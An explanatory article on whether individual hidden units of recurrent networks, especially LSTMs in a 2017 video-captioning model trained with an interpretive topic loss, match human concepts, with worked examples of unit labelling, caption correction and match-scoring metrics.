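# Matching the Hidden Units of Recurrent Neural Networks with Human Concepts

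## Recurrent networks, hidden units and concepts

A recurrent neural network is a model that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the frames of a video, one item at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called hidden units or neurons, and updates the list with each new item. These units hold all the information the network retains from earlier items. Training adjusts how the units respond to the input and to one another so that the network's output improves. Ordinary training does not favor units that individually represent something a person could name.

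Some hidden units in recurrent networks seem to correspond to human concepts. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text and found one unit that switches on inside quotation marks and another whose value falls steadily from the start of a line to its end. Other researchers have tried to build networks in which particular units stand for "dog" or "dancing". Alignment here means the degree to which one unit's activity corresponds to one concept, and does not refer to the goals of an AI system. Researchers hope that people who can interpret the units can also see why a network went wrong and correct it. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, give the example of a driver who wants to know why an autonomous car has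 reported an obstacle before deciding whether to trust it.

### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network follows one rule at every step:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current item in numerical form, and hₜ₋₁ is the list of hidden unit values from the previous step. W and U are tables of weights learned during training. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. A hidden unit is one entry of hₜ, and its new value depends on the old values of all the units and on the whole current input. The network uses the same W and U at every step, so it can process a sequence of any length.

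The rule makes it hard to store information over many steps because it recomputes every unit at each one. Information from the first word survives to the twentieth only if the weights reproduce it every time. Training is also difficult because the error signal that adjusts the weights has to pass backwards through all the steps, and it tends to shrink to almost nothing or to explode. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the shrinking.

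An LSTM gives each unit a second number, the cell state cₜ, which can hold a value over many steps. For a single unit the two state equations are:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The candidate gₜ is new content, between −1 and 1, that the unit could store. The three gates are each between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell state the unit keeps, with 1 meaning all of it. The input gate iₜ sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network receives. At each step, the network computes the candidate and the gates from the current input and the hidden units' previous values. Because the unit adds new content to the old instead of replacing it, error signals can travel back over many steps while the forget gate stays near 1.

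*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski et al., 2019) describes how a unit could use these gates to make a verb agree with its subject. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Suppose a candidate of 0.9 means a singular noun and −0.9 a plural one, and the unit starts with an old value of −0.4 in its cell state. This example uses invented numbers and rounds the gates to fully open or fully shut.

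| Word read | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate g | Cell state c | Output gate o | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |

At "boy" the unit discards its old value and stores 0.9. It holds that value for the next two words and outputs nothing. At "cars" the candidate value is −0.9, but the input gate is closed, so the unit doesn't store it. The output gate opens at the same step, just before the network predicts the verb, and the unit outputs tanh(0.9), or 0.72, which raises the probability of "greets" relative to "greet". If the forget gate had closed and the input gate had opened at "cars", the unit would have output −0.72 and made the wrong verb more likely. Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so small losses accumulate. With a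 forget gate of 0.9 at each word after "boy", the stored value would fall to 0.66 by "cars".

For three of the four words, the cell state holds the fact while the output is zero. Anyone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that the unit had nothing to do with grammatical number until the end. So it matters which of a unit's two values a study examines. Karpathy and colleagues coloured their text by the cell state, and Lakretz and colleagues also used it to trace number through a sentence.

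### From video frames to a sentence

Video captioning means writing a sentence that describes a clip. In the usual recurrent design, an encoder turns the video into vectors and a decoder turns the vectors into words. Yao, Torabi and colleagues (2015) set out this design in general form in *Describing Videos by Exploiting Temporal Structure*.

The encoder first uses a convolutional network, a model built for recognising images, to convert each frame into a list of features. Dong and colleagues take 28 evenly spaced frames from a clip and obtain 1,024 features for each from GoogLeNet, an existing image classifier whose weights they leave fixed. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the frames forwards and backwards, so the vector vᵢ for frame i also reflects what happens before and after it. This lets the network represent actions such as walking, which may not be visible in any single frame.

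The decoder is another LSTM that generates one word at a time. Before each word, an attention mechanism computes a score for every frame from the frame's vector and the decoder's previous hidden units, then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three frames give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The decoder takes the previous word and the weighted sum of the frame vectors as input, updates its hidden units, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It repeats this until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

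Attention addressed a fault in earlier systems, which averaged all the frames into one vector. Such an average cannot show which of two objects appeared first, as Yao and colleagues point out. *Sequence to Sequence* (Venugopalan, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) addressed the same problem without attention. It used a stack of two LSTM layers, with 1,000 hidden units each, that took in the frames in order and then produced the words in order.

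This work repeatedly uses two automatic scores from machine translation. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *BLEU* (2002), measures the share of short word sequences in a machine's sentence that also occur in sentences people wrote for the same input, and penalizes sentences that are too short. METEOR, from Banerjee and Lavie's *METEOR* (2005), matches single words, counting shared stems and synonyms as matches. It gives most weight to how much of the human sentence the machine's sentence covers, and penalizes scrambled word order. Both scores evaluate only the finished caption, so a network may do very well on them even if no one can interpret its units.

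### Where recurrent networks stand in 2026

Transformers have replaced LSTMs as the leading models in both language and captioning. The transformer, which now underlies large language models, uses self-attention instead of step-by-step recurrence, so each word draws directly on the words before it. In captioning, *MobiDiary* (2026) traces the shift from LSTM decoders, through LSTMs with attention, to transformer decoders, and *A Semantics-First Approach to Multimodal Video Captioning with Frozen Encoders* (2026) describes the latest systems as large language models joined to ready-made visual encoders.

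Recurrence has since come back, chiefly because it takes less computation on long texts. The number of comparisons in full self-attention grows with the square of a text's length (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). A recurrent state stays the same size however long the text becomes, though the model can no longer look up an individual earlier word. Mamba, a state-space model, carries context in such a state, and so does RWKV, which recasts attention as a recurrence. Several recent models combine attention with recurrence; Jamba has roughly one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers.

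Newer recurrent networks store their state in a different shape from older ones. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) describes how each word in Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 writes a whole matrix of numbers into memory. Young therefore looks for meaning in matrix-shaped patterns instead of single entries. Findings about LSTM units may not hold for these models and would need to be tested again.

### What it means for a unit to match a concept

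A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name and recognise, such as an object in a video, an action, or a grammatical feature like a plural subject. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022), a survey of research on single units in language models, defines a concept in text more narrowly, as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as ending in "-ed" or naming a city.

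"This unit represents dogs" can mean at least three things, and papers often shift between these meanings. The weakest is association, where the unit tends to be more active when a dog is present. A stronger one is readability, where someone who saw only the unit's value could tell whether there was a dog. The strongest is use, where the network relies on the unit for that concept when it produces its output.

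A unit's activity can be associated with a concept even when the concept can't be reliably read from it, especially if the concept is rare. For example, a unit might be active in 90% of clips with dogs and 30% of clips without them, which is a strong association. But if only one clip in twenty shows a dog, then about 14% of the clips that activate the unit contain one, and a person who took its activity to mean "dog" would usually be wrong. Numerical scores for a match differ partly in how heavily they penalise such false alarms.

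A network can carry information without using it for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with LSTMs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks find the right answer. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal vectors. For one version of the network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

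Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task. An artificial task showed more clearly that networks encode information they don't need. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and the experimenters inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded less of this irrelevant information.

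The probe in these experiments took a whole vector as input, so the results do not identify any particular unit. They are still relevant to claims about single units, because if a vector can vary with a property that is irrelevant to the task, so can one number within it. To show that the network uses the information in a unit, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the unit to zero (ablation) and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. If the output does not change, the result is hard to interpret, since other units may hold the same information.

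The common methods correspond fairly well to the three claims. Looking at a unit's activity, or counting how often it coincides with a concept, gives evidence of association. A probe restricted to one unit tests whether the concept can be read from that unit, and ablation tests whether the network uses it. Sajjad and colleagues list weaknesses in each method. Judgement by eye is subjective, a probe may memorise its training examples, and ablation becomes unmanageable for groups of units because there are so many possible combinations. This last problem is serious if networks store concepts as directions (weighted combinations of many units), as much later research assumes.

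### Training for a match or searching for one

Karpathy et al. and Lakretz et al. searched trained networks for units that matched concepts. Dong et al. instead changed the training by adding an interpretive loss, a penalty that grows when the network's features fail to predict the topics in people's descriptions of a video. They argue that analyzing a network after training can explain it but cannot produce one that is easier to understand, which leaves people little chance to correct its errors.

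A unit in a finished network that matches a concept is evidence about what ordinary training produces, provided the match isn't due to chance. The language model that Lakretz and colleagues examined has 1,300 hidden units, and anyone who compares that many units with a long list of concepts will find some close matches by chance. Testing on fresh data or ablating the unit can help identify these. A match is much less surprising when training rewarded it, but researchers still need to test whether the unit responds to anything besides its labelled concept, and whether the decoder depends on the unit when writing the caption.

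## A video captioning network trained to match units with topics

Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing presented their captioning network in 2017 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The decoder learned to produce the sentences that people had written about the training videos, as in any captioning network, and the encoder also had to predict which topics those sentences mentioned. After training, the researchers labelled individual encoder units with a topic. If a caption left out the dancing in a video, a user could name "dance", and a procedure would increase the activation of the units with that label and adjust the network.

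The labelled units are the outputs of the encoder's bidirectional LSTM. The decoder's hidden units have no labels.

### Turning descriptions into topics

The clips came from YouTubeClips, a collection of 1,970 short videos of sports, animals and everyday activities, with about 40 English descriptions for each. Dong and colleagues used 1,200 clips for training, 100 for choosing settings and 670 for testing.

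The researchers grouped the words in the descriptions into topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. They did this because most words apply to only a few clips, and an encoder trained to predict each word would treat "man" and "guy" as separate targets.

The model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary. Here a clip's document is all its descriptions joined together. The model assumes that, for each word in the document, a topic was drawn randomly from the document's mixture and then the word was drawn randomly from that topic. Suppose a clip's mixture is 70% a dog topic and 30% a grass topic, and "dog" has a probability of 0.2 in the dog topic and 0.01 in the grass topic. The chance that any given word in the document is "dog"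 is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143.

Only the words are known, so the computer has to work backwards to the topics. One way is Gibbs sampling. The computer first gives every word in every document a random topic. It then goes through the words many times and redraws each word's topic, favoring topics that are common in the rest of the document and topics in which that word is common. For example, suppose the word "run" appears in a document where 12 other words currently belong to a grass topic and 3 to a sports topic. If "run" makes up 5% of the grass topic and 10% of the sports topic, the two options have weights of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 and 3 × 0.10 = 0.3, so the computer picks the grass topic two times out of three. (The full method also adds small constants to these counts.) After many passes, words that tend to occur in the same documents end up in the same topic.

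Dong and colleagues set the number of topics to 100. The topics have no names when the model produces them, so the researchers named them after their most probable words. Some topics are easy to recognise, such as "dog, tail, barking, wagging, small", but others are mixed. The top words of the walking topic are "walking, walks, race, turtle, walk", and "run" appears in the topic for grass and fields. A unit that matched the walking topic perfectly might therefore respond partly to turtles, and a person who assumed from its label that it responded only to walking would be wrong.

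Each clip receives a list s of 100 zeros and ones, with a one for every topic that occurs in its descriptions. The researchers chose yes-or-no values to make it easier to link units to topics later. This discards the proportions, so a topic that accounts for two words counts as much as one that accounts for two hundred. The labels also depend on what people mentioned, which may differ from what the clip shows. If nobody mentions the sofa under the cat, the target for a sofa topic is zero, and training discourages the encoder from indicating the sofa.

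### The interpretive loss

The network learns by reducing a combined loss. For one clip x with a description y, it is:

L = −log p(y | x) + λ ‖f(v̄) − s‖²

The first term is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to the description a person wrote. In the second term, the interpretive loss, v̄ is the average of the encoder's 28 frame vectors, and f is a small network that turns this average into 100 topic scores. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between these scores and the zeros and ones in s. The weight λ sets how much the topics count relative to the captions.

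If there were only three topics and a clip contained only the first, s would be (1, 0, 0). If f gave scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the squared errors would be 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, totaling 0.14. The researchers used λ = 0.1, so this clip would add 0.014 to the loss. A four-word description would add 2.77 if each word received a probability of 0.5. The topic term is much larger with all 100 topics and an untrained network, since a score of 0.5 for every topic would add 2.5 after weighting.

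Dong and colleagues chose a weight of 0.1 because it gave the best performance on the 100 validation clips. They report no results for other weights, so it's unclear whether a stronger penalty would have made the units easier to interpret, or how much worse it would have made the captions. Training adjusts f, the encoder's LSTM and the decoder together.

The researchers decided against omitting f and setting each unit equal to one topic, because the encoder's output would then be a copy of the topic list, which might harm the captions. A list of "man", "dog" and "walking", for instance, doesn't show who is walking. They also rejected a large and complex f, because it could recover the topics from complicated combinations of many units without making the units themselves easier to understand. They compromised on a network with two layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs.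 They argue for this choice but report no experiment with a simpler or more complex f. Some later video models assign a named concept to each unit directly.

The compromise has a weakness because the loss depends on the output of f, not on any single unit. For example, if a network has a unit a that stands for "dog" and a unit b that stands for "grass", it could instead have two mixtures, p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2, neither of which stands for a single topic. Since a = p + q and b = p − q, and f begins by computing weighted sums, changing its first weights can recover a and b exactly. The topic scores and the penalty then stay the same. The decoder also begins by computing weighted sums of the encoder's output, so the captions need not change either.

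The combined loss therefore does not favor one unit per topic over a mixture of units. The LSTM could create such a preference, because its gates and tanh function act on each unit separately and make some mixtures harder to produce than others, but it would take an experiment to tell whether it did so here. Other researchers have used losses that constrain individual units. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes a loss for image networks that makes each filter in a high layer either respond with one consistent pattern, for example to the heads of animals, or stay inactive.

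### Linking units to topics

After training, the researchers still had to find out which unit went with which topic. One common method searches for the image patch that activates a unit most. They decided against it because a still patch can't show actions such as playing or eating. Their own method, prediction difference maximization, removes units one at a time. For a clip whose descriptions contain topic i, it selects the unit

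j* = arg maxⱼ ( [f(v̄)]ᵢ − [f(v̄ without unit j)]ᵢ )

The computer records the score that f gives to the topic, sets one unit to zero, computes the score again and restores the unit. It repeats this for every unit and links the topic to the unit whose removal lowers the score most.

For example, three units might have average values a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and c = 0.4 in a clip of a dog on a lawn. If we simplify the topic scores to weighted sums, they could be 0.9a + 0.3b − 0.2c for "dog" and 0.1a + 0.8b + 0.2c for "grass".

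| Topic | Score with all units | Drop without a | Drop without b | Drop without c | Linked unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.15 | −0.08 | a |
| grass | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | b |

The negative drop means the score for "dog" rises when unit c is absent. In this clip, the method sensibly links unit a to "dog" and unit b to "grass".

The unit matched with a topic can change from clip to clip. In another clip of a dog on grass, the values might be a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.4. The score for "dog" is then 0.28, and removing b lowers it by 0.27, while removing a lowers it by 0.09. Unit b is therefore matched with "dog" as well as "grass". Over the whole training set, a topic can be matched with several units, and vice versa. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, but keep only one topic per unit "for simplicity" and don't state how they choose it.

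A person who relied on such a label would think of grass whenever unit b became active, even when a dog had activated it. Three of the four researchers later treated this as a central problem in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2019), which names neurons that fire for unrelated concepts as an important reason why networks are hard to interpret.

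The method also sets no minimum drop, so the unit that ranks first gets the label, however small its lead. Even a network that spread "dog" almost evenly over a hundred units would have a unit labelled "dog", so the existence of a label is not evidence of a match.

### When removing one unit changes nothing

The method can also miss the units that matter. Suppose the score for "dog" is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two units. If both activations are 1, the score is 1, and removing either unit alone leaves it at 1. Each unit therefore gets a drop of zero, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

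A two-layer network can compute this function as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use such a network to show why methods that change one input at a time underestimate inputs whose effect has reached its ceiling. Prediction difference maximization always selects a unit, so it can label the wrong one, which is worse than giving no label. If a third unit with a value of 1 adds just 0.05 to the score, removing it causes the largest drop, and the method labels it "dog".

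Trained image classifiers often behave like this. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed either a zebra's head or part of a body from a picture of zebras and gave the altered pictures to five well-known classifiers. The probability of "zebra" never fell by as much as 0.01, because the remaining stripes were enough. These experiments removed parts of pictures rather than units, so they don't show that the captioning network had redundant units. But the interpretive loss doesn't prevent redundancy, since two units that both indicate dogs incur no extra penalty.

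Gu and Tresp propose testing how well the classifier does with one feature alone. When the output is the maximum of three features with values 1, 1 and 0, their method gives the first two a score of 0.5 each and the third a score of 0, while removing features one at a time gives all three a score of 0. Removing pairs of units would also reveal the redundancy in min(1, a + b), but a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. It would also miss the redundancy among three units that can replace one another.

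Setting a unit to zero causes a separate problem. The output of an LSTM unit lies between −1 and 1, so zero is the middle of its range and doesn't necessarily mean that something is absent. Suppose a fourth unit, d, has a value of 0.9 in every clip and a weight of 0.9 in the score for "dog". Setting it to zero lowers the score by 0.81, more than the 0.72 for unit a in the table above. Unit d would receive the label "dog" even though it has the same value for cats and motorcycles.

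A similar method from the same year avoids this error. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) average the result over values the missing feature might plausibly have had. Unit d always has the value 0.9, so replacing it with a plausible value doesn't change the score. If unit a is typically 0.1, replacing its 0.8 with 0.1 lowers the score by 0.63, so a ranks above d. They also remove whole patches of pixels at once, because they expected that removing a single pixel would have little effect on a network. Hidden units have no neighbours in this sense, so it's less obvious which ones to remove together.

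Even without these errors, prediction difference maximization would only show which units f relies on, and the decoder doesn't use f when it writes a caption. The researchers don't report ablating the "dog" unit during captioning to see whether the word "dog" disappeared.

### Caption quality and action recognition

Dong and colleagues compared their network with one that had the same encoder and decoder but no interpretive loss. They also tested both encoders on a different task, recognising actions in UCF11, a set of 1,600 YouTube clips of 11 actions such as diving, biking and horse riding. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a new two-layer classifier on its output. They trained a third network with the same structure from random weights, using only the action clips.

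| Network | BLEU | METEOR | Accuracy on UCF11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning network without the interpretive loss | 0.416 | 0.295 | 88.50% |
| Captioning network with the interpretive loss | 0.446 | 0.297 | 91.13% |
| Network trained only on UCF11 | – | – | 90.13% |

The poster by Dong and colleagues specifies that the BLEU column is BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words. The network's BLEU score of 0.446 was the highest among the 2017 comparison systems that used only features of single frames. A hierarchical recurrent network, h-RNN, scored 0.443 on BLEU and had a better METEOR score, 0.311. With extra features for motion, h-RNN reached 0.499 on BLEU and 0.326 on METEOR.

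The interpretive loss evidently didn't make the captions worse, although the researchers had expected a conflict between features that people can understand and features that work well. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* still listed building interpretability into training without harming performance as an open problem. The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers call the gain in BLEU significant, but they report a single score for each network and no repeated training runs. METEOR rose by only 0.002.

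Better captions also don't show that single units match topics, because the topic list could improve the encoder even if every topic remained spread over many units. The list summarises about 40 descriptions of a clip, whereas each training example for the decoder is one description. A network trained with the same topics but with its units deliberately mixed would have shown whether the improvement came from this extra information or from matching units with topics.

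The researchers interpret the UCF11 result as a sign that interpretable features are more general. The accuracies correspond to 708, 729 and 721 correct answers on 800 test clips. The captioning network trained with the loss leads the network trained only on UCF11 by eight clips, or one percentage point, which is about the standard error of each accuracy. Its lead of 21 clips over the captioning network without the loss is harder to attribute to chance, but it might come from what the encoder learned from the topics, many of which concern actions, rather than from any match between topics and single units.

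The way the researchers divided the clips inflates the accuracies. They picked 800 clips at random for training and used the other 800 for testing. According to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), the clips for each action in UCF11 fall into 25 groups of four to seven, and those in a group share features such as the person, the background or the viewpoint. Because the split was random, most test clips almost certainly had at least one related clip in the training set. The chance of this is about 87% for a test clip from a group of four and about 98% for one from a group of seven.

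A classifier can then succeed by recognising a familiar lawn or swimming pool. The Center for Research in Computer Vision tells users of *UCF101*, a larger successor of UCF11, to keep each group entirely in the training set or the test set, because the clips in a group come from one long video and dividing them between the sets would lead to high scores. All three networks had the same advantage, so the split doesn't by itself explain their ranking, but the ranking may partly reflect how well each encoder preserves the background.

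Dong and colleagues didn't compare their accuracies with those of other systems, citing a lack of standard splits, but a standard procedure did exist. The original setup for UCF11 divides the clips into 25 predefined parts and tests on each part in turn. Ravanbakhsh, Mousavi and colleagues (2015) followed it in *Action Recognition with Image Based CNN Features* and reached 89.5% at best, though this isn't directly comparable with an accuracy from a random split. Accuracies on UCF11 have since risen well above those in both papers. Rahaman and Rahman (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis*, report 98.12% with a network that combines a vision transformer for appearance with a convolutional network for motion.

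### Plots of unit activity

The evidence about single units comes from two sets of plots. For the first set, Dong and colleagues picked topics at random and, for each topic, averaged every unit's activity over test clips that contained it. They show results for "dog", "girl", "walk" and "dance". In the network with the interpretive loss, the plots have sharp peaks at particular units, and the researchers judged this network easier to interpret than the one without the loss.

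This is useful evidence because the clips were new to the network and the topics weren't hand-picked. If the encoder had mixed the topics thoroughly, sharp peaks would be unlikely. But the plots show averages, and an average of 0.6 for a unit could mean that it is at 0.6 in every dog clip, or that it is at 1 in six clips out of ten and at 0 in the rest. The plots also don't show how active the "dog" unit is in clips of cats, horses or empty lawns. They support the claim that some units are associated with topics, but they don't show how far to trust a unit's label. The researchers gave no numerical score for the match across all 100 topics, though others were then developing such scores for image networks.

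The second set of plots shows unit activity over time in individual clips. For each clip, the researchers chose some topics from its descriptions and others that were absent or easy to confuse with them, then plotted one unit per topic. The units for topics in the descriptions were more active. In one clip, the "horse" unit was inactive in the first frame, and in another, the "woman" unit was active only in the third frame. The researchers conclude that the units detect topics when they appear.

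The training did little to make units active only in the frames that show their topic. The labels apply to whole clips, and the interpretive loss depends only on each unit's average over 28 frames. A unit at 0.84 in three frames and at zero in the others averages 0.09, so it has the same effect on the topic scores as a unit that stays at 0.09 throughout. The encoder also reads the frames in both directions, so the "horse" unit could become active before a horse comes into view. Good timing might still develop, since GoogLeNet's features differ between frames with and without a horse. Testing this would require labels for individual frames, to compare how often the "horse" unit is active when a horse is visible and when it isn't.

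### Correcting a caption through its units

The researchers' main practical argument for labelled units is that they let ordinary users correct the network. A user who sees an inaccurate caption only has to name the missing topic. The correction then takes two steps.

In the first step, activation enhancement, the computer looks up the units linked to the missing topic. It calculates each unit's average activity in a set of training clips that contain the topic, and adds that average to the unit's value in the current clip. For example, if the topic "dance" has two linked units with values of 0.1 and 0.2 in the current clip and averages of 0.6 and 0.5 in the training clips, both units rise to 0.7. The other units don't change. The researchers expect the decoder to produce a more accurate caption from the changed values, which they write as v*.

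This changes only one clip. In the second step, correction propagation, the computer retrains the encoder to produce the raised values by itself. It minimises

‖v′ − v*‖² + μ ‖θ′ − θ‖²

where v′ is the output of the retrained encoder, and θ and θ′ are the encoder's weights before and after retraining. The first term is large when the new output is far from the corrected values. In the example it starts at 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.61, and shrinks as the two units approach 0.7. The second term penalises changes to the weights, so that the encoder doesn't fit this one clip at the expense of all the others. The number μ sets the balance between the two.

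To test whether a correction carries over to new footage, Dong and colleagues chose 20 test clips with inaccurate captions, cut each in half, corrected the network on the first half and tested it on the second. They used two halves of the same clip because the test set was small and varied and rarely contained the same error twice. For 17 of the 20 clips, the new captions were more accurate and included the missing topic. In one clip of polar bears, the network had failed to mention the animals in any part of the video, but after the correction it described them in the second half.

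Retraining on these clips did no visible harm to the other captions. After the researchers had applied the corrections for all 20 clips in turn, BLEU was 0.449 and METEOR was 0.298, both slightly higher than before. The 20 clips came from the test set, so some of the rise may be due to the corrected clips themselves.

The result for the second halves is encouraging but narrow, because both halves of a clip usually show the same animals in the same place and light. The experiment can't show whether the retrained encoder recognizes polar bears better in general or has only learned to raise its "polar bear" units for that stretch of ice. The researchers go well beyond this evidence when they write that similar errors "will never occur in future unseen data". The success rate is also uncertain because there were only 20 clips. If these were a random sample of the network's errors, 17 successes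 would be compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 97%.

The researchers also report no study with outside users, although ease of use is the main advantage they claim for the procedure. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* distinguishes tests of whether explanations help people with a real task, tests in which people judge the explanations, and tests that use a substitute measure without involving people. The correction experiment resembles a real task, but it does not show whether people unfamiliar with the system would notice what a caption lacked and choose the right topic from a list of 100.

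The experiment comes closer than any other in the paper to showing that the decoder uses the labelled units, because the captions changed after the researchers raised those units. But it lacks a comparison with other units. The researchers could have raised the same number of randomly chosen units by their own averages in clips with dancing, then retrained the encoder in the same way. If this had corrected far fewer captions, it would have shown that the labels help identify which units to raise. The researchers could also have raised all the units by their averages in those clips. That would move the clip's whole vector towards that of a typical dancing clip, and might produce the word "dancing" even if no single unit represented it. If so, users could correct captions by naming a topic even in a network whose individual units had no labels.

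## How the match between a unit and a concept is scored

To score how well a unit matches a concept, a researcher needs two lists: the unit's activity in every frame, and a label for every frame showing whether the concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that 19 existing evaluation methods all compare two lists of this kind, though some of the methods look very different. Dong and colleagues did not score the match between units and concepts.

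### The main scores

Suppose 50 of 1,000 video frames show a dog. A unit fires in 100 frames, meaning its activity exceeds a chosen threshold, and 40 of those frames show a dog.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unit is silent | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the scores below except the last follow from these counts, with firing treated as 1 and silence as 0.

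| Score | Definition | Value | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold accuracy | Share of frames in which firing and label agree | 0.93 | Readability |
| Precision | Share of firings that show a dog | 0.40 | Readability |
| Recall | Share of dog frames in which the unit fires | 0.80 | Readability |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.53 | Readability |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Frames with both a firing and a dog, divided by frames with at least one of them | 0.36 | Readability |
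| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random dog frame has higher activity than a random frame without a dog, counting ties as half | 0.87 | Association |
| Correlation | How closely activity and label rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | 0.54 | Association |
| Variance explained | Share of the unit's variation that the label accounts for | 0.29 | Association |
| Change after ablation | Change in the network's output when the unit is set to zero | Needs a new run | Use |

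Precision matters most to someone who sees the unit fire and wants to know whether there is a dog. In this example, assuming there is one would be wrong six times out of ten. A unit that fired in every frame would have perfect recall, so recall means little without precision. F1 and IoU are low if either is low, and they always rank units in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, which swaps the two names, so their "recall" is the precision in the table.

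The ROC curve plots the share of dog frames above a threshold against the share of other frames above it, for every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correlation in the example is

(0.040 − 0.100 × 0.050) / √(0.0900 × 0.0475) = 0.54

The numerator is the share of frames with both a firing and a dog, minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. The denominator contains the variances of the firings and the labels. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, 0.29, so whether a dog is present doesn't explain the other 71% of the unit's variation. This is a reason to be cautious about calling it the "dog" unit.

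An LSTM unit could mark dogs with strongly negative values. A threshold for high activity would miss this link, but correlation would show it as a negative number. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that scores using the full range of activity did somewhat better than scores based only on whether a unit fires, probably because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

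If ablating a unit (setting it to zero) lowers the probability of "dog" in captions from 0.50 to 0.35, the unit might represent dogs, or it might support nouns in general. A researcher can distinguish these possibilities by also measuring the change for "horse" and "car". Prediction difference maximization measures such a drop only in the topic scores.

Other changes to a network's activity can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. The survey describes an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before the edit. An edit that changes the output therefore doesn't prove that the network normally produces its output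 that way.

### Rare concepts

In the example, a unit that never fires would have an accuracy of 95%, higher than the 93% of the unit that fires in 40 of the 50 frames with a dog. AUC can stay high even when most of a unit's firings are false alarms. If there were ten times as many frames without a dog, and the unit fired in the same share of them, there would be 600 false alarms. Precision would fall from 0.40 to 0.06, but AUC would stay at 0.87.

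Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scores fall when a unit's labels are wrong. They took the correct labels for a unit, deleted half of them at random, and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. In a second test, they added random labels until there were twice as many. When labels were missing, correlation fell this much for 99% of units, AUC for 53% and accuracy for only 24%. If a concept appears in one frame in 1,000, deleting half its labels lowers the accuracy of a perfect unit by 0.0005, which is below the threshold.

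Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Precision and recall each failed one test. In the dog example, removing half the dog labels leaves recall at 0.80 but lowers F1 to 0.32.

A score can pass these tests and still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also examined units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and accuracy 0.72. Output units may differ from hidden ones, so this comparison of scores is less certain than the failures on rare concepts, which follow from how the scores are calculated. The simplest check is to report how common the concept is and what score a unit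 that never fires would get.

### The best of many units

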